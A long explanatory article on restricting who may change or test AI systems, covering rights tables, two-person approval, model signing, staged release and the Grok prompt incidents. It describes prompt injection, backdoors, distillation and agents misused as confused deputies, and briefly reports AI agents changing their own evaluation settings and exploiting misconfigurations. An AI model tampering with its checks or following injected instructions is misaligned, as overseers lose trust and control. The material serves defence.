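# Restricting who may change or test an AI system, and the privacy and security practices that support it

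## What is restricted and what the restriction protects against

Access control for an AI system means deciding who may use it, change it or test it for faults, and enforcing those decisions. Most of the rules come from ordinary computer security, but AI complicates them. Anyone who can reach a trained model's file can copy it, and anyone with the right login can quickly rewrite the plain-English instructions that often govern part of the system's behaviour. Engineers cannot tell exactly how the system will behave from the file or the instructions, so someone has to test it, and testers need their own access.

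### The parts of a system, and three permissions

A *model* is a trained neural network, including its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A *system* is what a company builds around a model, with a user interface, connections to data and filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, that one model can underlie many systems with different risks.

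Most systems also have a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the operator places before anything the user types. An *API* (application programming interface) lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive outputs while the weights stay on the developer's computers. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights.

Permission to *use* a system covers sending it inputs and using the outputs. *Change access* is permission to alter anything that determines the system's behaviour, including its weights, system prompt, filters, training data and settings. *Test access* is permission to probe the system to learn what it can do or where it fails.

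Using, testing and changing a model are harder to separate in practice than on paper. On the server, a tester with an ordinary account looks like a customer asking unusual questions. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API is changing its weights, even if the company sells this as a product feature. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates attackers who can only submit queries from those who have "model control", and it counts both public fine-tuning APIs and downloadable weights as sources of model control.

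### Why an altered model is worse than a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing what the user asked. NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this variety "indirect". The weakness lies in the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel and so can treat text they should only read as a command. Hurel and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot leak private data to an external server when it processed the email.

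A jailbreak or an injection leaves the model unchanged. Hurel and colleagues write that the effect of a jailbreak resets after the session. An *altered model* is structurally different, and every later user gets the altered version. An attacker can alter a model by poisoning its training data, fine-tuning it, removing safety controls, or inserting a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour the attacker has chosen. The people affected have done nothing unusual and may have no sign that anything is wrong. An altered model can also be hard to repair. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

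A jailbreak can have effects that outlast the session, even though the model itself resets. Any leaked data stays leaked, other people can use the same method, and some attacks also work on other models. But each new user has to choose to try the jailbreak, whereas an alteration to the model affects people who made no such choice.

Editing a system prompt falls between the definitions. Hurel and colleagues reserve "model manipulation" for changes to the model itself, and a prompt edit leaves the weights unchanged. The edit still affects users in much the same way, as happened when someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation. Permission to edit the prompt is therefore change access, even though the damage is easier to end because an operator can restore a prompt far more quickly than it can retrain a model.

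### What testing gives away

A model's answer to a test question shows whether it can do the task, whatever the questioner's motive. Refusals are informative too. Hurel and colleagues list refusal patterns among the data that even the shallowest access exposes, and someone who has mapped where a model refuses knows which refusals to try to get around. A criminal can later use the same weakness that a friendly tester found, unless the developer has fixed it.

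Someone who collects a model's answers in bulk can also use them for *distillation*, which means training another model on them until it reproduces the first model's abilities. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models by abusing an API with automated queries, which would not have required a break-in. NIST reviews research that found it impossible to extract an exact copy of a model through queries, but a competitor who wants only the model's abilities doesn't need an exact copy.

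Hurel and colleagues drew up their list of threats in workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their real-world examples mostly involve criminals, competitors and careless suppliers rather than evaluators. The list is good evidence of what access makes possible, but it gives little indication of how often testers misuse that access, especially when the tester is a reputable outside body.

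### What the controls protect, and the rules they rest on

Security specialists sort security failures into three categories. *Confidentiality* fails when someone obtains what they should not have, such as a copy of the weights. *Integrity* fails when the system stops doing what its owner intends, as when a poisoned coding assistant suggests insecure code. *Availability* fails when legitimate users cannot get an answer, for example because an intruder has deleted the deployed model. NIST keeps this scheme for generative AI, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, and adds a fourth category, misuse enablement, for attacks that defeat the restrictions on harmful output. The addition is useful because a jailbroken model can help someone write malware while remaining secret, unaltered and available.

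Much of the protection comes from rules in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue that predates the current concern with AI. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. *Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that nobody holds all the permissions needed to abuse it and hide the abuse. For example, NIST says that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records.

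*Two-person approval*, which NIST calls dual authorization, is a rule, enforced by the system, that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. Two people can still collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty, and getting a second approval takes time in an emergency. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control*, a version of the rule for guarding physical material, also requires each person to be capable of spotting an incorrect procedure. That condition is easy to overlook when applying the rule to software. For example, a manager who approves a training script without being able to read it would not meet it.

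NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (The name follows an executive order of September 2026 that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The project lists model weights, training and test data, and configuration settings among the components to protect. It was still in development as of October 2026, so an organisation setting up controls today has to do much of the adaptation itself.

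The depth of a tester's access also matters. With *black-box* access, a tester sees only outputs. With *grey-box* access, the tester can see or adjust some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the tester sees everything, including the weights. Hurel and colleagues place fine-tuning at the grey-box level, so on their scale a tester with far less than full access may already be changing the model. If an organisation grants "grey-box access" without saying whether testers may change the model as well as inspect it, the more dangerous permission is left undefined.

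### Whose access needs a decision

The old rules fit staff best, and contractors nearly as well. NIST counts contractors and guest researchers as organisational users, meaning people the organisation treats as equivalent to employees, and one of its stricter controls forbids privileged access for anyone else. Most customers only need to use the system, though some want to fine-tune it.

*Outside evaluators*, people or bodies independent of the developer that test a model by agreement with it, do not fit well into these restrictions. The deeper the access they need, the more the developer has to treat them like its own employees, but the value of their verdict depends on their independence. Access given outside the company can also reach people nobody approved, as happened with the unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Uninvited researchers test a public product without any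 agreement, and their traffic may look just like an attacker's. If a developer has no policy for them, whether they can continue will in effect depend on what its abuse filters happen to block.

The last group is AI *agents*, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools and taking in the results as they go. An agent that runs under an engineer's login has the engineer's permissions, and an attacker can use prompt injection to exploit those permissions. NIST's definition of least privilege already covers such agents, since it extends to processes acting on a user's behalf. An agent that summarises bug reports doesn't need permission to edit the system prompt, even if its human supervisor has it.

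### Structured access and its cost

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which a developer keeps control of a model and lets others use it under restrictions. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) says these arrangements should prevent people from using an AI system harmfully, whether or not they intend harm, and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The second aim protects the first, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain even a carefully built model to remove its safeguards.

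His argument rests on the fact that software is both information and a tool. Withholding part of the information is a crude way to control the tool, as Microsoft researchers found with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive outputs, they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could do everything with the model, and the rest could do nothing. Information also cannot be recalled, and recipients pass it on. This happened to Meta a year later. In February 2023 it distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

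An API lets a developer control more finely who uses a model and for what. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI approved users, ruled out applications such as spam, monitored use and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. It could also change the rules as it learned more.

The same limits can also keep people from finding faults. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022), Shevlane conceded that outside researchers who cannot study a model cannot gain the understanding needed to ensure its safety. By 2026, Hurel and colleagues were describing this as the state of the field, with developers restricting access out of concern for security and evaluators lacking the information they need. Shevlane hoped that better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and outside research. For example, a researcher might send the developer a tool for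 analysing a model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. He considered it an open question how much such results could reveal before they helped someone rebuild the model.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. He replied that publishing a model spreads less power than people suppose. Each recipient can use the model but has no say over how others use it, and those best placed to exploit the technology often have power already. Employees, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. This is a fair answer to the claim that release equalises power, but it doesn't show that developers will choose well whom to let in. For that reason, he looked to governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access.

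### Open weights

None of these controls restricts people who download open weights, which are model weights a developer has published for anyone to use. The API limits, monitoring and filters are separate from the weights, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. The maker of WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals from 2023, claimed to have built it by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J 6B on malware-related data.

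Researchers have stripped safeguards from closed models too, through a fine-tuning API, but according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removal takes far fewer resources once the weights are public, and it is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible and international. Misuse of open models is also harder to trace, a finding of the International AI Safety Report highlighted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). Attackers can also use an open model, whose internals they can see, to work out hostile inputs, and NIST notes that these sometimes work on models available only through an API.

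Whether this justifies restricting release is disputed. A 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet support restrictions and recommended building the capacity to monitor and to act later. An organisation that builds its product on an open model can still control who edits its system prompt and who retrains its own copy, and its users need that protection as much as any other users do. However, it cannot stop someone else from running another copy with the safeguards removed.

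## Listing what can be changed and deciding who may change it

An organisation can only restrict changes to the parts of a system it knows about, so it starts by listing everything that affects the system's behaviour. It then names an owner for each item and decides who may read it, propose changes to it, approve them and put them into the live system.

### The component list

The weights and the system prompt are the obvious entries on the list of what can be changed. Filters belong on it too, because loosening one changes what users can get out of the system without touching the model. So do *retrieval documents*, the files that the system searches for material to give the model along with the user's question. If an assistant answers questions about refunds from a policy document, editing that document changes the answers just as editing the prompt would. The people who can edit it may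 work in customer support, where nobody thinks of them as being able to change the system.

*Tools* are programs the model can call, for example to look up an order or send an email. The entry for a tool should cover its permissions and the written description the model uses to choose between tools. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. This means someone can redirect an agent just by rewording a description.

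Training data belongs on the list if the organisation ever retrains its model. An edit to this data has no effect until the next training run, and by then nobody may connect it with the new model's behaviour. *Evaluation settings* are the test questions, scoring rules and pass marks used to decide whether a new version is good enough to release. Anyone who can lower the pass mark can get a worse model released, but these settings are easy to leave off the list because they don't affect live answers.

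Firms can check their own lists against published ones, though these have gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, tells model developers to record and monitor training settings, infrastructure and access settings, among other things. Access settings matter because anyone who can edit them can grant themselves every other right. The list doesn't name system prompts or retrieval documents, the two components that are easiest to edit. They might fall under "orchestration configurations", but a firm that copied the list without checking this could miss them. In an outline on *predictive AI* (models that forecast or classify rather than generate text), NIST (2026) adds machine-learning libraries and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter such a model's behaviour.

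Engineers can find items missing from the list by tracing every file, setting and service that contributed to one answer from the live system. They can then do the same for the steps a new version goes through before release.

### Owners and rights

The owner of a component is a named person who keeps its entry correct and decides who holds rights over it. Someone with *read* access can see the component. The right to *propose* lets them submit a change that has no effect yet, the right to *approve* lets them decide that a proposal may go live, and the right to *deploy* lets them install it. Reading a system prompt usually does little harm, but anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so read access to weights needs as much care as the right to alter them.

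Splitting the rights this way means nobody can both write a change and put it into the live system. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends separating the people who prepare training data from the people who evaluate the model. Someone who does both jobs can put the test questions into the training data, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass because it was trained on the answers.

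The same logic applies to the permissions themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that no single person should request, approve and apply the same privilege. Otherwise an administrator can get around every other separation by adding themselves to two groups.

### Standing roles, conditional rules and temporary elevation

A *standing role* gives a person rights that come with their job and last until someone removes them. Roles suit daily work and rights that do little harm on their own, such as proposing a prompt edit that somebody else must approve. They are also easy to audit, because a reviewer can read the list of people in each role. But the rights are always active, even at times when only an attacker would use them.

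A *conditional rule* grants a right only if certain facts hold when the person asks, for example that they are using a company laptop and the change has a reference number. Conditional rules suit rights that are safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others. "Nobody may approve their own proposal" is one such rule, and a small team needs it if the same people take turns writing and reviewing. Change windows, which permit changes only at specified times, are another example. NIST mentions them in its discussion of change restrictions, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-5* reproduces.

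Conditional rules are harder to audit because a reviewer has to work out who would get access in each situation. They also fail if the system checks the conditions only once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, not at each request, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

Under *temporary elevation*, a person normally lacks a permission, requests it for a stated purpose, and loses it after a set time. This suits rare and dangerous work, such as repairing a live model during an outage. The Cloud Security Alliance describes three ways to do it. The system can give the person the permission, add them to a group that has it, or let them act through an account that has it. Waiting for approval causes delay, and a firm whose only approver is asleep during an outage will be tempted to create a permanent exception,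 so it needs a second approver on call.

A firm that doesn't know which access rights should be permanent can start with temporary ones. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests logging the purpose of each access to learn which roles need permanent rights. If the same engineer requests the same right every morning, a permanent role is probably better.

### Programs and AI agents as holders of rights

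A *service account* is a login for a program, such as a job that retrains a model every night. NIST's outline suggests giving each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs the model its own identity. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

An AI agent needs tighter limits than an ordinary program with the same rights, because anyone who can get it to read their text may be able to use those rights. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an invented example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to files throughout the system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

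Denying the agent write access to logs, as the agencies recommend, would have stopped this. So would checking whether the person asking, as well as the agent, had the right to delete logs.

The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys. Staff should keep a register of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents running. The system should refuse any unregistered agent. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. If an agent passes a task and its permissions to another agent, the grant needs an expiry time and a record of who gave it.

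It is less clear whether an agent should ever approve a change. The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a human approver when the stakes are high. However, agents that run on the same model may all follow the same hidden instruction, so they are a weaker check than two people. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a change that reaches every user is unlikely to be low-risk. It therefore seems sensible to let agents propose changes to a live system but have people approve them.

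Agents can also be the subject of a test. OpenAI says that AI agents at the company changed evaluation settings in July 2026. The subject of a test must hold no rights over it, including its questions, scoring code, pass mark and recorded results. NIST's general catalogue has a similar rule for people, under which independent assessors do not assess their own work.

Leaving an agent's name out of the rights table isn't enough to restrict it. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The practices also call for limiting an agent's network access to a strict list of permitted destinations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident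 practices*. If the scoring code is on a machine outside that list, an error in the rights table alone won't give the agent access to it.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs a customer-service assistant on a model it has fine-tuned. Each of the firm's 25 engineers and 4 service accounts can change the live assistant's behaviour alone. This happened without planning, because the firm gave the same production role to every engineer who joined and to the service accounts for retraining, copying documents, monitoring and releasing software.

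The firm decides that six engineers may propose changes and four others may approve them. The remaining 15 may read some components but change none. The owners are managers who hold no rights over the components themselves.

| Component | Owner | Read | Propose | Approve | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Head of modelling | Retraining account | 2 model engineers | 2 technical reviewers | Release account |
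| Training data | Head of data | Model engineers, technical reviewers, retraining account | 2 model engineers | 2 technical reviewers | Release account |
| System prompt | Head of product | All 25 engineers | 2 product engineers | 2 risk reviewers | Release account |
| Retrieval documents | Head of customer support | All 25 engineers | 2 product engineers | 2 risk reviewers | Release account |
| Tools and their descriptions | Head of product | All 25 engineers | 2 product engineers | 2 technical reviewers | Release account |
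| Filters | Head of safety | Product engineers, risk reviewers | 2 product engineers | 2 risk reviewers | Release account |
| Evaluation settings | Head of testing | Test engineers, risk reviewers | 2 test engineers | 2 risk reviewers | Release account |

The release account can read whatever it installs and should install only what a reviewer has approved. The retraining account writes new weights to a holding area, where they stay until a model engineer proposes them. The account that copies documents also writes to a holding area, and the monitoring account can only read logs. No one can read the weights, so reviewers judge a new version by its test results.

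The test engineers can propose changes only to the evaluation settings, because nobody who changes the assistant should also write the tests used to evaluate it. The separation isn't perfect, because the risk reviewers approve both the system prompt and the tests. A larger firm could avoid this overlap by appointing more reviewers.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, and takeovers are independent, we can roughly estimate how much the firm gains. Under the old arrangement, one account is enough, so the chance that an attacker can alter the assistant is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. Under the new one, an attacker who works through the engineers' accounts needs at least one of the six proposers and at least one of the four approvers, so the chance is (1 − 0.99⁶) × (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 0.2%. The chance is actually a little lower because each reviewer can approve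 only some components.

This result does not hold if the release account can install files without proof of approval. An attacker who takes over the account then needs nobody else, and the total rises to about 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk would come from that one service account, so the firm should make deployment depend on an approval that the account cannot forge.

The 1% figure is invented, and takeovers are rarely independent. An attacker who breaks into the firm's login system, or a dishonest administrator, may gain control of both proposers' and approvers' accounts. Someone who controls the retraining account could also hide a backdoor in weights that the reviewers then approve in good faith. Changes also take longer. An engineer who used to correct the prompt in five minutes now has to propose the correction, or find someone who can, and then wait for a reviewer.

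### What published guidance asks for

NIST's most direct rule on change access is control CM-5 of its general catalogue, which STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces. It requires organisations to define, document, approve and enforce physical and logical restrictions on who can make changes. Only qualified and authorised people should be able to initiate changes. A firm that documents restrictions but doesn't enforce them in its systems, or the reverse, has therefore met only part of the control.

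Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces NIST's controls, lists four enhancements to CM-5. One requires automated enforcement with audit records, and another requires two-person approval for changes to components that the organisation chooses. A third, which SPARTA's *CM-5(5)* quotes in full, limits who can change production systems and requires periodic review of those privileges. CM-5 itself is in all three of NIST's *baselines*, its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Automated enforcement is only in the high baseline. Two-person approval is in none of them, so an organisation that wants it has to add it.

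NIST's overlays, which are meant to adapt its catalogue to AI, are late. When NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, it was aiming to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it instead issued the annotated outline on predictive AI. The outline has sample text for 11 controls, including least privilege, but lists CM-5 only among further controls that might be added. NIST then planned to release public drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026).

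When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. Overlays for generative AI, AI developers and agents are due to follow, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The delay matters less for CM-5 than for other controls, because the overlays assume that an organisation already follows the moderate baseline, which includes CM-5. But a firm with a chatbot lacks official advice on how CM-5 applies to a system prompt or a set of retrieval documents.

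RAND, a US research organisation, concentrates on the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access by role and privilege, encrypting the weights and keeping them on secure servers rather than local devices. The fuller table in RAND's *Deploy* lists 19 controls on weights, including a central inventory of production models and regular checks for unauthorised modification. RAND does not specify which roles a firm should create, so its controls help protect the weights but give a firm little help in filling in that row of the rights table.

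HITRUST, a US body that certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement specific to deployed models. An organisation must restrict who can access and modify them, following least privilege. Its policies on approving, revoking and periodically reviewing access must cover these models, as must its authentication policy, which should call for either a second proof of identity besides a password or a similarly strong method.

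A HITRUST assessor first looks for a policy on each of these points, then for a procedure to carry it out. The assessor next examines the AI system itself, using a sample where possible, to confirm that the restrictions are in place. Finally, the assessor checks whether the organisation measures how well the restrictions work and has a process for dealing with the problems it finds. HITRUST's example test mentions model files in formats such as .pth and .gguf, but an assessor who looked only at those files could pass a firm where any engineer can rewrite the system prompt. Whoever commissions the assessment should therefore ask the assessor to test every row of the rights table.

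The Cloud Security Alliance gives the most detail on who should do what. It asks model developers to map roles to the stages of a model's development, and to prevent any one person from training, validating and deploying a model without independent oversight. The machine-learning, security and compliance teams should all sign off before a new or updated model environment goes into production. This is demanding for a small firm, which may not have all three teams.

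### How the list goes wrong

A list of what can be changed can soon become outdated because engineers keep adding components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical organisation whose agent sorts customer-support tickets. The organisation connects a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent continues to rely on old permission decisions. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Adding a component is a change, so each new component should have an entry on the list, an owner and an approval before it goes live.

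Shared accounts also undermine the table. If five engineers share a login, the log records that the login was used to change the prompt, but not which engineer used it. The firm also cannot remove one person's access without changing the password for all of them. One person who knows both a proposer's and an approver's password can satisfy a two-person rule alone, and the records will look correct. Agents that share keys have the same problem, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre identifies shared keys as a way for attackers to impersonate agents. If a shared account is unavoidable, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a checkout system, in which one identified user takes the account for a set period.

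People also keep permissions after leaving the jobs that required them. In the worked example, a product engineer who becomes a risk reviewer and keeps their old permissions can approve their own prompt edits. The Cloud Security Alliance says model developers should remove access immediately when people leave or change projects, including any credentials stored by the release software. It requires a review of everyone's access at least once a year and suggests doing it quarterly. An annual review alone could leave that engineer able to both edit and approve prompts for most of a year. The firm should therefore link removal to its personnel records and use the reviews to find any access that was not removed.

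Personnel records don't cover service accounts and agents, so they can't be used to decide when to change or remove those accounts' access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checked the agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then modify contracts and approve payments, and these actions look legitimate in the audit logs because the agent was allowed to do both. Each of these accounts therefore needs a named human owner, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends. When that owner leaves, the firm should assign a new one or close the account.

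## Approving, signing and releasing a change

A firm's release process has to enforce its decisions about who may propose, approve and install changes. Suppose a product engineer at the firm with the customer-service assistant wants to add one line to the system prompt telling the assistant to keep its replies under 100 words.

### From request to approval

The engineer begins with a written request that gives the exact new text, the reason for it, the test results that would stop the release, and the version to restore if something goes wrong. The engineer should set the stopping conditions before running any tests, because a bad result is easy to explain away once the average looks good.

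A test machine then runs the same customer questions through the assistant with the old prompt and the new one, repeating each question several times because a model's answers vary. The engineer attaches both sets of answers to the request.

Even a one-line change to a system prompt deserves broad testing. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line about output length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that engineers investigating complaints then removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model.

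A reviewer then reads the request and the answers, and approves or refuses the request. The approval covers only that exact text, so if the engineer later corrects even a typo, the reviewer has to approve the new version. Otherwise a dishonest engineer could get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a harmful one.

### Hashes and signatures

Software can detect such a swap with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. An unchanged file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The approval software can record the hash of the text the reviewer read and compare it with the hash of the text submitted for release.

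A hash doesn't show who produced a file, and an attacker who replaces the file can also replace a hash stored beside it. A *digital signature* addresses both problems. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. A program calculates the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but creating a signature requires the private key. A signature copied onto a different file fails this check because the file's hash is different.

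A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, is a standard format for signing these files together. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published it in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file and writes the hashes into a list called a *manifest*. The program then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model is unchanged. The format also allows datasets and configuration files, so our firm could include its system prompt and filter settings.

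Before loading a new version, the *serving machine*, which runs the live assistant, checks the signature on the manifest with the public key, recalculates the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest. If either check fails, it does not load the new version and continues to run the old one.

The machine must also check that the signature came from the expected signer, because an attacker can make a valid signature with their own key. The signing tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore checks a signature against a named identity. Sigstore is a free signing service that ties signatures to a person's or program's login, so the signer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. OMS also works with a company's own certificates or with plain key pairs.

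Two sites that distribute models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the OMS signing standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it. Signatures help people check the models they download, but a firm still has to set up its own serving machines to check the models they load.

A signature check also succeeds if someone hid a backdoor in the weights before the signing, and the backdoor then goes live. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs stored files but doesn't cover a model's outputs or the origin of its training data. The draft proposes a way to cover them, but it is not a standard. Listing a dataset in an OMS manifest shows that nobody has altered the dataset since the signing, but not that the model learned from it. Google (2025) hopes to extend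 signing to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof records that machines can read, which could automate much of the work of responding to an attack.

Signatures on old versions remain valid, so an attacker who cannot sign anything new could still reinstall last year's prompt and its flaws. The serving machine therefore also needs a short list of the versions it may currently run, and changes to that list need approval.

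In our firm, the approval software holds the private key and signs a version only after recording approval from someone other than the proposer. The release account can install signed files but cannot sign them, so it cannot forge an approval. It must also be unable to turn off the signature check.

### Release to a small share of users

The new prompt now goes to perhaps 1% of users, while everyone else keeps the old one. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, known as a *soak period*, the firm widens the release in steps. Monitoring software compares the two groups, for example on complaints and requests for a human agent, and stops the release if the new version does clearly worse.

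How long to wait depends on how rare a fault the firm wants to catch. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and the new line causes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000. If the new version receives 1% of conversations, it handles 1,000 in the first day, and the chance that the mistake has occurred at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After three days the chance is about 95%. Someone still has to recognise the mistake, and a customer who gets a wrong but friendly answer about a refund may not complain for weeks.

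*Rollback* means putting the previous version back. It requires a complete, signed copy of that version and an engineer who has practised restoring it. Restoring a large model can be slow. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company took around 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in April 2025 because it wanted to keep the service stable. Rollback also can't undo what people have already done based on the model's answers.

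### The Grok cases

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what can happen when a prompt change skips these steps. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change through without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet, and that Musk was not involved.

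xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, since users could see the prompt. That is a generous reading. Openness helped the public to find the change, but only after it had affected Grok's answers, and nothing had stopped one employee from making it.

The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Whatever users asked, Grok began telling them about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted. Newsday (2025) describes such replies to questions about baseball and a streaming service's name. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar reply when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. The answers were so alike that she concluded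 someone had hard-coded them.

xAI published its explanation nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat reproduces the statement, which called the change unauthorised and said that someone had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a monitoring team working around the clock. As VentureBeat notes, xAI did not name the person or explain how the change had got past the review.

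### Rules that people follow and rules that systems enforce

According to Babuschkin, in February an employee changed the prompt without asking. By May xAI had a review process, but someone got around it. A company can write "every prompt change needs a second reviewer" in its handbook while any engineer's login still lets them edit the live prompt. People follow such a rule when they remember it, agree with it and have time. In his remark about culture, Babuschkin treats the February incident as a failure to follow such a rule, which an employee better adjusted to xAI's culture would have avoided.

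Under an enforced rule, the engineer's mood and background matter much less, because the serving machine won't load a prompt without a signature that depends on somebody else's approval. But even an enforced rule can be bypassed if an administrator is able to turn off the signature check, or if the live service takes some of its instructions from a file the check doesn't cover. Since xAI never said how its review failed in May, outsiders can't tell whether someone ignored a handbook rule or bypassed an enforced one.

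A firm can check whether its system enforces the rule against unapproved changes by trying to break it. An engineer uses each type of account to try to install a harmless, unapproved prompt change on a copy of the live system. If any attempt succeeds, at least part of the rule depends on people choosing to follow it. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes its release software.

### Whether xAI's remedies held

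The first public setback came within two months, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when an update to code that feeds into the Grok bot brought back a set of old instructions. They included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and directions to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blames the update but doesn't call it unauthorised.

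So the July failure shows that controls on the prompt file are too narrow if other code can add instructions, not that an employee again evaded review. The serving machine should check all the standing instructions that reach the model, whichever files they come from. A hash of that text would have changed on the night of 7 July, and a machine that compared it with the approved hash could have stopped the bot from running.

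xAI was also slow to act on the problem. It says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at around 3 p.m. Grok kept replying for at least roughly three hours after xAI noticed the problem. A monitoring team helps much more if whoever is on duty is allowed to pause the system without waiting for a manager.

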